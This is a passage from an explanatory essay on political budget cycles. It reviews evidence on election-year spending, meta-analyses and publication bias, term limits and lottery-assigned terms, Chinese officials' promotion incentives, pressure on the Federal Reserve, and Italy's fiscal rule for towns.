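Election monitoring can also push politicians to manipulate the budget. Susan Hyde and Angela O'Mahony studied 94 developing countries between 1990 and 2004 and found that governments were most likely to do this when foreign observers monitored the election. Observers make ballot-stuffing risky, which gives politicians a reason to seek votes by legal means instead, such as raising teachers' pay.

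Two findings count against the idea that cycles belong to new democracies. First, Afonso and colleagues found that spending rises around elections in the EU, whose members are mostly established democracies. They used quarterly data, which may pick up movements that annual data miss. Second, half of the elections in emerging and developing economies between 1975 and 2022 were held under undemocratic governments, and de Haan and colleagues found that budgets deteriorated about as much around those elections as around democratic ones.

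An autocrat who cannot lose may still want a very large margin of victory, to discourage rivals and show local bosses who is in charge. If so, a budget cycle does not prove that a government fears defeat. Researchers disagree, however, about where these cycles occur. According to de Haan and colleagues, Shmuel (2020) studied 119 countries and found the largest cycles in weak autocracies and new democracies, and no clear cycle in strong autocracies or established democracies.

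### The two meta-analyses

The two main meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, seem to disagree about whether the cycle exists.

Philips (2016), in *Seeing the forest through the trees*, combined 1,198 estimates from 88 studies. The studies measured budgets in different ways, so Philips converted each result into a partial correlation. This is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely a budget item follows elections after the study has allowed for other influences:

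r = t / √(t² + df)

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, a measure of its margin of error, and df is roughly the number of observations. The formula adjusts for sample size, so a result doesn't appear strong just because the study is large. A t of 2, about the usual threshold for statistical significance, corresponds to a correlation of 0.20 in a study with 100 observations but only 0.05 in one with 1,600.

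In election years, spending and debt rose and revenue fell, with correlations of about 0.05 in size. The budget balance worsened, with a correlation about twice as large (−0.11). Correlations below 0.10 in size are small by the usual convention. A correlation of 0.05 means that elections account for about 0.25% of the variation that other influences leave unexplained. Philips found signs of publication bias but concluded that a small, real cycle remained after correcting for it.

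Mandon and Cazals (2019), in *Political Budget Cycles*, examined 1,037 estimates from 46 studies and found "little, if any" systematic evidence that national leaders manipulate budgets to be re-elected. They found much clearer evidence that researchers report their results selectively, although selective reporting had declined over 25 years.

Selective reporting leaves a trace in the published numbers. A small study has a large standard error, so it needs a large effect to reach significance. If researchers put the insignificant results in a drawer, the small studies that appear in print will be those that happened to find large effects. Without selection, small studies would miss by more than large ones, but in both directions. The test looks for a link between a study's result and its imprecision:

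reported effect = true effect + bias × standard error

Cazals and Mandon (2016) applied it to 1,331 estimates in an earlier working paper, also titled *Political Budget Cycles*. They estimated a true effect of between 0.021 and 0.033 and a bias of between 0.64 and 0.92 times a study's standard error. With a true effect of 0.03 and a bias of 0.8, a study with a standard error of 0.05 would report 0.07 on average, more than double the true effect. The t-statistics also bunched around 2, where a result becomes publishable, and the average reported effect more than halved between 1992 and 2014.

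In that version they concluded that leaders do manipulate budgets, but by less than researchers had claimed. Three years later, with fewer estimates, they were no longer confident of even that. Since their conclusion changed when they trimmed their own sample, the effect must be close to zero.

Mandon and Cazals disagree with Philips partly because they included different studies. Philips included studies of single countries and of local governments, where spending cycles tend to be stronger, while Mandon and Cazals used only cross-country studies of national budgets. They also included unpublished papers, which should contain more null results, whereas Philips used only peer-reviewed articles. Philips tested for bias but did not correct the headline averages for it, which was Mandon and Cazals's main aim.

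Much of the remaining difference between the two meta-analyses is in how the results are described. A correlation of 0.05 that survives some correction is close to one of 0.03 after a stricter correction, and de Haan and colleagues cite both meta-analyses as evidence of a statistically significant but economically small cycle. In both projects, the effect was clearest in the budget balance. In the 2016 working paper, the evidence for spending and revenue separately was weak after correction, but the balance still worsened. That would happen if some governments spend more before elections and others cut taxes, since either choice increases the deficit.

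The correction for publication bias may be too large, though. If small studies tend to cover new democracies, where cycles really are larger, their results will look biased even if every researcher was honest. That would not explain why t-statistics bunch around 2, so some selection for significant results is almost certain, but how much is less clear.

Neither meta-analysis establishes where cycles are strongest. Mandon and Cazals found that political institutions mattered most, but they found no difference between rich and poor countries. Philips listed democracy and development among the factors that matter, yet found no effect of GDP and took this to suggest that rich and poor countries are equally susceptible. Philips's method could not measure these influences well, because it recorded whether a study had controlled for democracy rather than how democratic the countries were.

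The research supports a small average election cycle in the budget balance, with larger cycles in some places. The newer studies in the table above report effects of about half a percentage point of GDP, but researchers still have an incentive to publish striking results.

### What moves within the budget

A government can try to please voters without a bigger budget by spending the same money differently. Allan Drazen and Marcela Eslava tested this with data on every municipality in Colombia in *Electoral Manipulation via Voter-Friendly Spending* (2010). Before elections, the kinds of spending that mayors could target at particular voters rose and other spending fell, a shift that might not have shown up in the deficit.

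Annual data can also hide a cycle. Suppose a region spends 20% more than usual for two months before the vote and 20% less for two months after it. If all four months fall in one year, the annual total is unchanged. Akhmedov and Zhuravskaya used monthly figures and found a large but short-lived cycle in Russia, with money shifting towards direct payments to voters. They argue that annual data had led earlier researchers to underestimate cycles. Philips's results for spending fit this, since studies with monthly or quarterly data tended to find larger effects than those with annual data.

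Afonso and colleagues give a detailed breakdown for the EU. Their election period is the quarter of the vote and the three before it. In that period, spending other than debt interest was higher by 0.49% of GDP:

| Type of spending | Rise, in points of GDP |
|---|---|
| Transfers, subsidies and other primary spending | 0.29 |
| Public investment | 0.09 |
| Pay of public employees | 0.08 |
| Goods and services for day-to-day running | 0.03 |

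These governments spend about 43% of GDP excluding interest, so the increase is roughly one euro in every ninety they spend. The figure for investment is the least certain, and it was no longer statistically significant when Afonso and colleagues looked at quarter-to-quarter changes. Highly indebted countries did not follow the general pattern, and coalition governments held back some kinds of spending before elections.

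Revenue did not change detectably in the EU study, but governments may still time their tax decisions around elections. Afonso and colleagues cite Clemens Fuest and co-authors, who studied 22 countries from 1960 to 2014 and found that governments often put off tax increases until after an election, especially increases in income tax and VAT.

The evidence that governments favour the most visible items is less clear. Across the studies that Philips collected, day-to-day spending, capital spending, health and education showed no reliable rise. Grants from one level of government to another showed the strongest effect, more than double the average for all spending. Researchers have found such increases in grants to Portuguese towns, English local authorities and Italian regions. A grant lets a national politician favour a particular place, and the local mayor can announce the result.

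Public investment is the budget item that matters most for the long term, and the findings on it seem to conflict. Margarita Katsimi and Vassilis Sarantides, as summarised by Afonso and colleagues, found that governments in 19 rich countries shifted money from public investment to current spending around elections between 1972 and 1999. In the EU study, however, investment rose slightly.

The conflict may come from looking only at the election year. In *Now or Later?* (2016), Sanjeev Gupta, Estelle Liu and Carlos Mulas-Granados found that public investment in 80 democracies from 1975 to 2012 grew fastest roughly two years before an election and then slowed. A bridge takes time to build, so a minister who wants to open one before the vote has to start early. In the last year, a pension increase will reach voters sooner than another bridge. Afonso and colleagues also found that some of the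 increase in investment began before their election period.

A slowdown in investment before a vote does not mean that elections reduce investment overall. Elections may lead governments to favour projects that can be finished within a term, such as a bypass, over a rail tunnel that takes 15 years. Panel studies are poorly suited to measuring an overall reduction because they compare different years in the same country. If elections hold investment down by the same amount every year, for example because a government neglects its water mains for decades, the country constant absorbs the whole effect and no cycle appears in the data.

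The budget after an election is a better guide to lasting harm. In the emerging and developing economies that de Haan and colleagues studied, the rise in spending before elections was especially clear in the government's wage bill. Governments reversed part of this rise in the year after the vote, but mainly by cutting capital spending, and they did not reverse the rise in the deficit. De Haan and colleagues therefore warn that deficits can ratchet upwards from one election to the next. If a country held five elections in 20 years, added 0.6 points of GDP to its deficit each time and reversed none of it, its deficit would end up three points higher. Some governments may make the correction later than the year after the vote, which would weaken the ratchet.

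Public wages are hard to cut, whereas a government can postpone a road without dismissing anyone. Budget pressure seems to lead to cuts in investment outside elections too. According to Channel Africa, a South African broadcaster, a 2026 IMF paper on 39 countries in sub-Saharan Africa found that deficits between 2021 and 2024 exceeded the approved budgets by about 1.3% of GDP on average, and that governments often responded by cutting capital spending. The paper also found that budget discipline weakened before elections, according to Nairametrics' *IMF says unrealistic budgets widening deficits across sub-Saharan Africa*. Elections may therefore harm investment in these countries by adding to budget pressure that already falls mainly on investment.

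### The elections of 2024

Eighty-eight economies, with more than half the world's population, held or expected to hold national elections in 2024. In its April report that year, the IMF called these elections the most acute risk to public finances. It estimated that election-year deficits are about 0.4% of GDP higher than forecast a year earlier. It expected the average deficit worldwide to fall from 5.5% of GDP in 2023 to 4.9% in 2024.

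A year later, the IMF's *Fiscal Outlook Worsens amid High Uncertainty* (2025) put the 2024 deficit at 5.0%. This was almost exactly as forecast, but revised data put the 2023 deficit at 4.9%, so the expected improvement had not occurred. The IMF attributed the outcome to subsidies, benefits and other spending left over from the pandemic, and to rising interest costs.

Individual countries don't show a clear pattern either. Deficits exceeded the April 2024 forecast by 0.8 points of GDP in the United States and 1.1 in Britain, both of which voted that year. But Kenya overshot by 1.5 points with no election due until 2027, after protests forced its government to withdraw planned tax increases. India and Mexico also voted in 2024, and their deficits were slightly below forecast. Mexico's deficit still grew from 4.3% of GDP to 5.7%, but the IMF had expected the increase, and comparing deficits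 with forecasts misses any election-related increase that forecasters expected.

The year 2024 is a poor test of election effects because most large countries voted, leaving few without elections for comparison. An effect of 0.3 points is also easily lost among data revisions of that size. The year will be more useful as part of a longer panel.

### An American law and its dates

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law that Donald Trump signed on 4 July 2025, shows how a government can schedule gains before an election and losses after it without changing the annual deficit much. The law created tax deductions for tips, overtime pay and people aged 65 or over. They applied to the whole of 2025, so people could claim them when they filed their tax returns in early 2026, several months before the November midterm elections. The law also introduced a work requirement for many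 adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. States had until January 2027, two months after the midterms, to begin enforcing it. Limits on a tax that many states use to help pay for Medicaid take effect even later. The new deductions expire at the end of 2028, a few weeks after the next presidential election.

A vote-seeking government would choose this order, but there are other explanations for it. States needed time to set up systems for checking who was working. Temporary tax cuts also look cheaper than permanent ones in official ten-year estimates. Some of the losses, including stricter work rules for food aid and the end of tax credits for electric cars, came before the midterms, and voters could read about the Medicaid changes long before they took effect.

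A single case can't establish a pattern, especially if it was chosen for its dates. A proper test would take every major tax and spending law over several decades, record when each one's gains and losses began, and check whether the losses began just after elections more often than chance would predict.

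## Officials who face re-election and officials who do not

Budget data show what governments do around elections, but not what they would have done with no election ahead. Researchers can come closer to learning this by comparing American governors in office at the same time. Some can run for another term, while others, known as lame ducks, cannot because state law limits how long they may serve.

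### Governors and mayors in their last term

Besley and Case (1995), in *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?*, compared governors who could run again with those who could not, between 1950 and 1986. Among Democratic governors, taxes and spending were both higher under lame ducks, whom a term limit prevented from running again. This is not what the idea of a pre-election giveaway would suggest. The prospect of another election seems to have restrained these governors, as one would expect if voters dislike loose budgets. In a working-paper version, Besley and Case also found signs that the Democratic party lost votes after one of its governors had been a lame duck. The party therefore had good reason to restrain such governors, but apparently could not.

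Restraint does not necessarily mean foresight. A governor can also keep taxes down by leaving the bridges to rust.

In *How Elections Matter*, List and Sturm (2006) studied a policy with a more obvious connection to the future, state spending on wildlife, forests, parks and other natural resources. Their data covered 48 states from 1970 to 2000, and the spending averaged about $27 per person a year in early-1980s prices. In their theory, most voters do not choose a governor on environmental grounds, but a few who support environmental policy and a few who oppose it care about little else. A governor who wants another term will therefore, they argue, court whichever of these groups is larger, while one who cannot run again no longer needs to.

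The results fit this theory. In most states, lame ducks spent about 4% more on the environment than governors who could run again. In the eight states with the highest membership of large environmental groups, such as California and Oregon, they spent about 6% less. The differences were larger, about 9% and 20%, where the governor's last election had been very close. They disappeared among governors who had won roughly two-thirds of the vote and had little need of extra support.

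So elections held environmental spending down in some states and pushed it up in others, depending on which voters officials had reason to win over. This is evidence against the idea that elections discourage every policy with distant benefits. But spending on parks and fisheries is only a loose measure of long-term investment, since much of it pays for things people enjoy the same year.

Voters can also judge officials on their honesty. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2010) used federal auditors' reports on how Brazilian municipalities had spent federal money. Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row, so second-term mayors cannot run for immediate re-election. The share of funds lost to rigged contracts, diversion and inflated invoices was 27% lower under first-term mayors than under second-term ones. The average municipality received about $2 million,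 of which a second-term mayor stole roughly $55,000 more than a first-term mayor.

First-term mayors were also much more likely to obtain federal grants for public works, and their lead grew as the election approached. But the prospect of re-election did not reduce violations that voters would have trouble noticing without an audit. First-term mayors seem to have behaved better mainly where voters could see the results.

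Apart from their re-election prospects, second-term mayors differ from first-term mayors because they have already won re-election and have had longer to learn how to steal. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared them with first-term mayors who went on to win a second term, and with first-term mayors who had the same amount of political experience. The gap in corruption remained in both comparisons. They found similar results when they compared towns where the previous mayor had narrowly won re-election with towns where the mayor had narrowly lost. They could not entirely rule out learning, but it would not easily explain why the gap was confined to the more visible offences.

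### Two effects that can cancel out

A simple comparison of lame ducks with other governors can hide the effect of elections altogether. If voters tend to keep able governors, a re-elected lame duck will be more able than the average newcomer but have less reason to work hard.

*Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) separates the effects of accountability and competence by using states that changed their term limits. Many states once limited governors to one term and later allowed two. Under the one-term limit, a governor was a lame duck from the first day, before voters could judge their work in that office.

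Some invented numbers show how the method works. Suppose that half of new governors are competent, and that only competent governors can produce a good result. They always do if they work hard, and do 60% of the time if they don't. They work hard only if they can run again. Voters re-elect governors who produce a good result and remove the rest, so every second-term governor is competent.

| Governor | Can run again? | Chance of being competent | Chance of a good result |
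|---|---|---|---|
| First term, one-term limit | No | 50% | 30% |
| First term, two-term limit | Yes | 50% | 50% |
| Second term, two-term limit | No | 100% | 60% |
| Second term, no limit | Yes | 100% | 100% |

Comparing first-term governors under one-term and two-term limits isolates the effect of incentives. Neither group has faced re-election, so they are equally able on average, and the 20-point gap between them comes from effort. To isolate the effect of competence, Alt and colleagues compare lame ducks in their first term with lame ducks in their second. Neither group can run again, so the 30-point gap comes from ability. Looking only within a state that has a two-term limit, where lame ducks do better than governors who can run again by 60% to 50%, could wrongly suggest that elections make governors worse.

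They applied these comparisons to 14 states that switched from a one-term limit to a two-term limit, using data from 1950 to 2000. The estimates below are relative to a first-term governor who could not run again.

| Outcome | Effect of being able to run again | Effect of having won re-election |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per person | −4.8% | −4.1% |
| Taxes per person | −3.9% | −3.0% |
| Interest rate on state borrowing | −0.06 points | −0.07 points |
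| Economic growth | +0.66 points | +0.45 points |

The last figure, for growth under re-elected governors, is not clearly different from zero. Otherwise the two effects are real and about the same size. This explains why Besley and Case, who extended their data to the mid-1990s in a 2003 paper, found that the difference between lame ducks and other governors had gradually faded. More than half of the lame ducks in their original sample had served under a one-term limit, a rule that only Virginia still has. As states changed their laws, a growing share of lame ducks had won re-election. On these estimates, such a governor would spend only 0.7% more than a newcomer who could run again, because greater competence offsets most of the lost incentive.

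Alt and colleagues also compared states that had always had a two-term limit with states that had no limit. Taxes were about 3% higher and borrowing costs about 0.12 points higher under second-term governors who could not run again than under those who could. The differences in spending and growth were too uncertain to count as evidence.

The main weakness of the method is that the two kinds of first-term governor mostly served in different decades. A job that might last eight years may also attract better candidates than one that ends after four. New governors averaged slightly more political experience after states allowed a second term, but the difference was less than two years and could have been chance. Some states may also have changed the law because they liked the governor they had. When Alt and colleagues left out the governors who were in office when the law changed, none of the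 effects disappeared and several grew.

A more basic problem is that the study counts low taxes and low spending as good performance. This follows earlier research in which voters punished governors for rapid increases in either. But a governor who neglected the water mains would score well on both. The interest rate is more informative about the long term, because it reflects what investors will accept on 20-year bonds. If elections made governors reckless with the state's finances, investors would probably charge more when the governor could run again, but they charged less. Investors care about whether the state will pay its debts, though, and a solvent state can still have terrible schools.

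### When a lottery sets the term

A few legislatures have assigned longer and shorter terms to their members at random. In December 1983, as Argentina returned to democracy, all 254 members of its lower house took office together. The constitution required half the seats to come up for election every two years, so half the members had to start with a two-year term and the rest with a four-year term. *Term Length and Political Performance* (Dal Bó and Rossi 2008), an early draft of the resulting study, reports that officials sorted the members into two groups with a similar mix of parties and provinces, then drew a ball from a lottery drum to decide which group would get the longer term. The groups had been about equally active in the weeks before the draw.

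The final version of Dal Bó and Rossi's *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians* (2011) found that longer terms led to more effort. *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports the details. In the first two years, while both groups were serving, members assigned four-year terms by lottery attended 2.5 percentage points more floor sessions and 6.3 points more committee meetings than those with shorter terms. They also introduced almost twice as many bills that became law. A second lottery in 2001 assigned senators terms of two, four or six years, and those with longer terms introduced about 49% more bills.

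Dal Bó and Rossi found that legislators with longer terms worked harder. Older theories predicted that they would work less, because any electoral reward would come later and they could spread the work over more years. The evidence did not support the natural explanation, that members with short terms were busy campaigning. Six-year senators did more than four-year senators in the first two years, when neither group had a campaign to run. In the lower house, the gap did not widen in the second year, when the short-term members were seeking votes. The researchers concluded that much legislative work takes time to bring rewards, and that people with short terms doubt they will still be in office to benefit. The effect was stronger among members in competitive seats, who had the most reason for doubt.

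State senators in Arkansas, Illinois and Texas also receive two-year or four-year terms by lottery after officials redraw the electoral districts. Titiunik (2016), in *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar*, found a less consistent pattern there:

| Sessions | Votes missed, two-year and four-year terms | Bills introduced, two-year and four-year terms |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, 1993–95 | 4.5% and 2.4% | 50 and 51 |
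| Texas, 2003 | 2.9% and 1.1% | 60 and 77 |
| Arkansas, 2003 | 3.1% and 3.7% | 21 and 31 |
| Illinois, 2003 | 11.1% and 10.7% | 80 and 68 |

The clear differences are in missed votes in Texas and bills in Arkansas. The gap in bills in Texas in 2003 is suggestive, and the others could easily be due to chance. Senators with short terms did not vote more in line with their districts in any state, although the usual argument for frequent elections is that they would. They did raise more money. In the last six months before the election, Illinois senators with two-year terms collected about $239,000 on average, compared with $102,000 for those with four-year terms. But *Is Four Twice as Nice as Two?* (2021), which covers Illinois and Texas from 1968 to 2010, found little sign that term length affected campaign spending, candidacies or turnout. The effect on money may therefore be less general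 than it appears from the 2003 figures.

In Arkansas, the lottery also affected when senators reached their term limit. Titiunik and Feher (2018), in *Legislative behaviour absent re-election incentives*, could therefore compare senators who, by chance, could not run again with others who could run once more. They found no effect on bills introduced, passed or co-sponsored, on resolutions, or on missed votes. With only 64 senators, they could rule out a very large drop in most kinds of output, but not a moderate one. Arkansas is also an unlikely place to find an effect, since these senators had won 88% of the vote on average.

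Counting bills measures legislators' effort but not how far ahead they plan, since a bill to rename a bridge counts the same as a bill to finance pensions for the next 50 years. A legislator with a six-year term has more reason than one with a two-year term to start a project that will produce results in year five, and this is useful evidence in favour of longer terms. But both terms would end long before a sea wall built for 2060 was needed. Titiunik also warns that giving longer terms to some members may not have the same effect as giving them to a whole chamber, because legislators respond to one another.

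### Promotion without voters

Chinese officials do not face competitive elections for senior posts, but they compete for promotion. The Communist Party decides whom to promote, and for decades it set local leaders numerical targets, with economic growth prominent among them. If only voters reward visible results, we would not expect Chinese officials to behave like officials who face re-election.

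In *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005), Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou studied the careers of China's top provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995. Leaders whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their jobs. Their careers depended more on average growth over their time in office than on growth in any one year. Unlike American voters, the Communist Party did not seem to judge leaders by how their terms ended, which makes sense because party officials have the records and are responsible for reading them.

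Other researchers dispute how much growth mattered. *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012), by Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu, found no evidence that growth earned anyone a higher rank in the party's Central Committee. Education, tax collection and ties to top leaders counted instead. Part of the disagreement may come from the level of government studied. *Does Performance Matter?* (2018), by Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan, found that economic performance mattered more for promotion in lower tiers of government than in higher ones. A party leader choosing future rivals may well care more about loyalty than someone choosing a county chief does.

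County officials in China behave rather like politicians before an election. In *China's Local Political Budget Cycles* (2009), Gang Guo used county data from 1997 to 2002 and found that spending per person grew fastest in a leader's third and fourth years in office. Guo argues that leaders wanted large, visible projects to show their superiors when promotion was likely. The timing shows that a spending cycle can exist without voters, but it doesn't prove the motive, because a new leader may simply need two years to get anything built.

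The party has since changed what it measures. In the mid-2000s it began to tie promotion to cuts in certain pollutants. In *Water Pollution Progress at Borders* (2015), Matthew Kahn, Pei Li and Daxuan Zhao studied rivers near provincial borders, where officials can usually let pollution flow to the neighbours downstream. The pollution that counted towards promotion fell, but heavy metals, which did not count, showed no improvement. In 2013 the party also told its personnel departments to stop ranking places by growth alone and to consider debt and the environment.

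These changes suggest that competition for office can favour a long-term goal if those who award the office can measure progress towards that goal and want to reward it. They also suggest that officials will neglect what nobody measures, whether they are judged by voters or by party superiors. The bias towards visible results may therefore have sources other than elections, although the Chinese evidence cannot show how much elections add to it.

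### Do voters keep a different kind of official?

Most of this evidence concerns incentives. Alt and colleagues come closest to measuring selection in the strict sense among governors, but their competence effect also includes experience. Governors gain that experience only if they win re-election, so the data cannot separate the effect of voters choosing well from the effect of four years of practice.

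One comparison holds experience equal. First-term governors who went on to lose or withdraw had taxes about 2.5% higher, and growth about 0.7 points lower, than those who went on to win. Voters evidently responded to something, but slow growth may have been bad luck, in which case they removed unlucky governors rather than bad ones.

The clearest evidence of selection comes from Brazil, where the government chose municipalities for audit at random. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2006) compared places audited before an election with places audited after it. Publishing the results beforehand cut the incumbent's chance of re-election by about 20%, and by more where there was a local radio station. This shows that voters will act on information about what an official has done, but not that the replacements were more honest.

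Strong re-election incentives may even make selection harder, as Fearon's distinction between choosing good officials and punishing bad results suggests. If every mayor behaves well before an election, voters cannot tell which ones would do so anyway. Smart and Sturm, in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*, argue that a two-term limit can help by making office less valuable. First-term politicians then have less reason to hide their real preferences, and voters can remove those they disagree with.

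None of these studies measures how patient re-elected officials are or how much they care about the future. List and Sturm assume that selection has little effect on environmental policy, and the lottery studies compare similar people by design. Politicians do differ from citizens in how they weigh present and future rewards, but that could reflect who chooses to stand for office. To test whether elections favour short-sighted people, researchers would have to measure how candidates weigh the future before a vote and then compare the winners with the losers. For now, there is much stronger evidence that elections change what officials do than that they select short-sighted people.

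## Rules and independent bodies that limit election-year policy

Incumbents can time policy to an election only if they control when policy changes. An independent central bank sets interest rates without the government's permission. A fiscal rule caps borrowing or spending and discourages governments from exceeding the cap. An outside forecaster makes a pre-election giveaway harder to disguise. A formula can raise pensions every year without a vote in parliament.

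The effects of these rules and independent bodies are hard to measure because countries choose whether to adopt them. A country whose voters hate inflation may set up an independent central bank and also have low inflation, but it might have had low inflation without the bank.

### Nixon and Burns

The Federal Reserve was legally independent when Richard Nixon became president in 1969. Nixon believed that Dwight Eisenhower's failure to stimulate the economy had hurt Nixon's 1960 campaign, and he did not intend to repeat the mistake. His friend and adviser Arthur Burns became the Fed's chairman in January 1970. At the swearing-in, Nixon joked that he respected Burns's independence but hoped Burns would independently conclude that the president was right.

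*Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) draws on the White House tapes, Burns's private diary and the daily schedules of 13 presidents. In March 1971 Burns wrote, "I am convinced that the President will do anything to be reelected". He and Nixon met 34 times in the second half of that year. In the autumn Nixon sent a stern letter demanding faster growth in the money supply, and in November Burns promised that the money supply would not shrink. Nixon knew that monetary policy takes months to work. In February 1972 he told Burns that he didn't care what the Fed did in April, but that its decisions before then could hurt them in November.

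Interest rates fell before the 1972 election. In the last quarter of 1971, they were more than 1.5 percentage points lower than the Fed's usual response to economic conditions would have made them. Votes on the Fed's rate-setting committee also suggest that Burns was pushing for loose policy. Between his appointment and the election, members cast 22 dissenting votes, 20 of them for tighter policy. From the election to Nixon's resignation, they cast 17, 12 of them for easier policy.

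Burns may also have believed his policy was sound. The economist Robert Hetzel argued in 1998 that Burns blamed inflation on causes such as union power, in which case low interest rates would have seemed fairly harmless to him. Drechsel replies that Hetzel wrote before the diary became public and did not discuss the evidence that policy was unusually loose. But Burns does not admit in the diary to giving in to political pressure, and he would have found it easier to give in if he thought low rates were harmless.

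### What the pressure did to prices

Drechsel counted more than 800 contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016, including 160 under Nixon and only six under Bill Clinton. A president might contact the Fed for advice in a recession, so contacts alone don't prove pressure. Drechsel therefore uses a statistical model to identify times when contacts rose, interest rates fell and prices increased, beyond what earlier economic data would predict. He also assumes that political pressure was the main reason for the burst of contacts in late 1971.

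Drechsel's main estimate is that half as much pressure on the Federal Reserve as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises American prices by about 7% over a decade. Ten extra contacts between the president and Fed officials in a quarter cut interest rates by about one percentage point immediately and left prices about 4% higher after several years. Nixon had 34 contacts, and half that number implies a price rise of about 7%.

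There was little sign that output rose, and unemployment did not fall, although an ordinary interest-rate cut does raise output in the same data. Drechsel suggests that firms and workers read in newspapers that the president is pressuring the Fed, expect higher inflation, and set prices and wages accordingly. In Nordhaus's model, only unexpected inflation creates jobs. A president who pressures the Fed in public may therefore raise inflation without raising output or employment.

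The 7% estimate is best read as a rough indication that the damage is large. The model assumes that prices start to rise, so only the size and persistence of the increase are findings. Late 1971 was also an unusual time, since Nixon had frozen wages and prices and ended the dollar's link to gold that August. Drechsel got similar results after adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s. But Handlan (2024), in *Discussion*, a set of slides on an earlier draft, pointed out that many of the estimated episodes of pressure fall in the 1970s, when oil prices jumped twice.

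### Does independence dampen the cycle?

In early 1997 Britain's chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, still set interest rates, and he rejected the Bank of England's repeated advice to raise them before the May election. Five days after Labour won, the new chancellor, Gordon Brown, raised rates and announced that the Bank would set them in future.

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers showed in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. Adam Posen objected that independence might not be the cause, because where banks and other financial firms have the political strength to oppose inflation, they may secure both an independent central bank and low inflation.

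In 2009, Sami Alpanda and Adam Honig found election cycles in monetary policy in developing countries without independent central banks, but not in advanced countries or in developing countries with independent central banks. This is consistent with independence preventing such cycles. But developing countries with independent central banks may also have stronger courts and a freer press, which could also explain the difference.

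Comparing countries before and after central bank reform gives a better idea of whether independence lowers inflation. Daron Acemoglu and co-authors did this in 2008 and found that it did so mainly in countries with moderate checks on politicians. Countries with strong checks had little to improve, and governments facing weak checks could ignore the new law. Government spending also tended to rise after reforms that worked, perhaps because politicians could no longer use monetary policy to please their supporters and turned to spending instead.

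Even a fully independent central bank might loosen policy before elections. In the model Drazen added to his review of the field, the incumbent controls the budget and an independent central bank controls money and interest rates. Suppose the government's heavy borrowing for a pre-election giveaway would push interest rates from 4% to 4.5%. The bank could let this happen, but a sharp rise during a campaign would draw criticism. It can prevent the rise by creating money to buy bonds. The money supply then grows before the election, even though the bank favors no candidate.

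Drazen calls this combination "active-fiscal, passive-monetary" and reports that American data are consistent with it. In 1987, the political scientist Nathaniel Beck had similarly found that the American money supply rose around presidential elections, but that the interest rates and bank reserves the Fed controlled more directly showed no such cycle. If this is how election-year money growth arises, a limit on government borrowing might stop it, but stronger legal protection for central bankers would not.

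### The Federal Reserve in December 2026

American law gives Fed governors terms of 14 years and lets a president remove one only "for cause". Donald Trump has been trying to fire one of them, Lisa Cook, since August 2025, citing an allegation of mortgage fraud. Cook denies the allegation and argues that Trump wants to force the Fed to cut interest rates. In June 2026 the Supreme Court blocked the removal while the case continues, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The Court did not decide whether the allegation would be sufficient cause, and said that Trump could try again after giving Cook notice and a chance to respond. The White House then set up a three-member committee, which includes Trump's top economic adviser, and called Cook to a hearing in December, which Cook has refused to attend.

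The Supreme Court gave the Fed special treatment but did not define how far it extends, according to AP's *What the Supreme Court’s ruling in the Cook case means* (2026). On the same day, the Court strengthened the president's power to fire other senior officials (Tippett, *Federal Reserve independence secures an important, but not final, victory*).

Removing one governor would not be enough to control interest rates, because the rate-setting committee has 12 voting members: seven governors and five regional Reserve Bank presidents. In December 2025 the governors voted unanimously to reappoint regional presidents, which some observers saw as an attempt to protect the Fed from Trump (Ma, 2025, *The Fed just ‘Trump-proofed’ itself with a unanimous move*). Former chairman Jerome Powell has also stayed on as a governor, so Trump cannot fill his seat.

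Interest rates have not followed the pattern of 1971. In September 2026, about seven weeks before the midterm elections, the Fed raised them for the first time in three years (CBS News, *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation*, 2026). Trump had chosen the new chairman, Kevin Warsh, and supported him after the increase (Ruberry, *Trump backs Fed’s Warsh following rate hike*, 2026). But on 6 December, two days before the Fed's last meeting of the year, Trump called for a "GIANT" cut (IANS, *Trump presses Fed for a big rate cut*, 2026). Inflation on the Fed's preferred measure was then 3.8%, nearly twice the Fed's target.

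The September decision is good evidence that the Fed was not trying to help the president's party. Legal independence may not explain the decision, though, because high inflation would have made a cut hard to defend under any arrangement. A harder test would be an election year with inflation near the target and a slightly weak economy, when a cut would be easy to justify.

### A rule for Italian towns

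Fiscal rules leave the budget with politicians but set a limit on it and penalize those who exceed it. Incumbents who overspend and win re-election bear the penalty themselves. An Italian mayor who overspent before an election, for example, could face a hiring ban and a cut in central government grants in the next term.

The best evidence that a fiscal rule can weaken a budget cycle comes from *Fiscal rules to tame the political budget cycle* (Bonfatti and Forni, 2019). Italy introduced its Domestic Stability Pact for local governments in 1999, exempted towns with fewer than 5,000 people from 2001, and brought capital spending under the rule from 2005. Bonfatti and Forni studied towns of up to 15,000 people from 2005 to 2012. The towns vote in different years, which helps to isolate the effect of an election.

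Capital spending changed noticeably before elections, but day-to-day spending did not. Bonfatti and Forni counted the election year and the two years before it as the pre-election period.

| Comparison | Pre-election rise in capital spending without the rule | How much smaller the rise was under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| All towns in the study | about 11% | about 80% |
| Towns close to 5,000 people | about 18% | about 75% |

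If a town just below the cut-off normally invests €400 per person a year, it would invest about €472 in a pre-election year. A similar town just above the cut-off would invest about €418.

The Italian government imposed the rule on every town above a certain size, so cautious towns could not choose to join. This makes the study much more convincing than most comparisons of countries. The estimates for towns close to the cut-off are more reliable, because larger towns invest about 60% less per person to begin with and differ from villages in many other ways. But mayors' salaries also rise at the cut-off of 5,000 people. Better pay might attract different candidates or make mayors keener to stay in office, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

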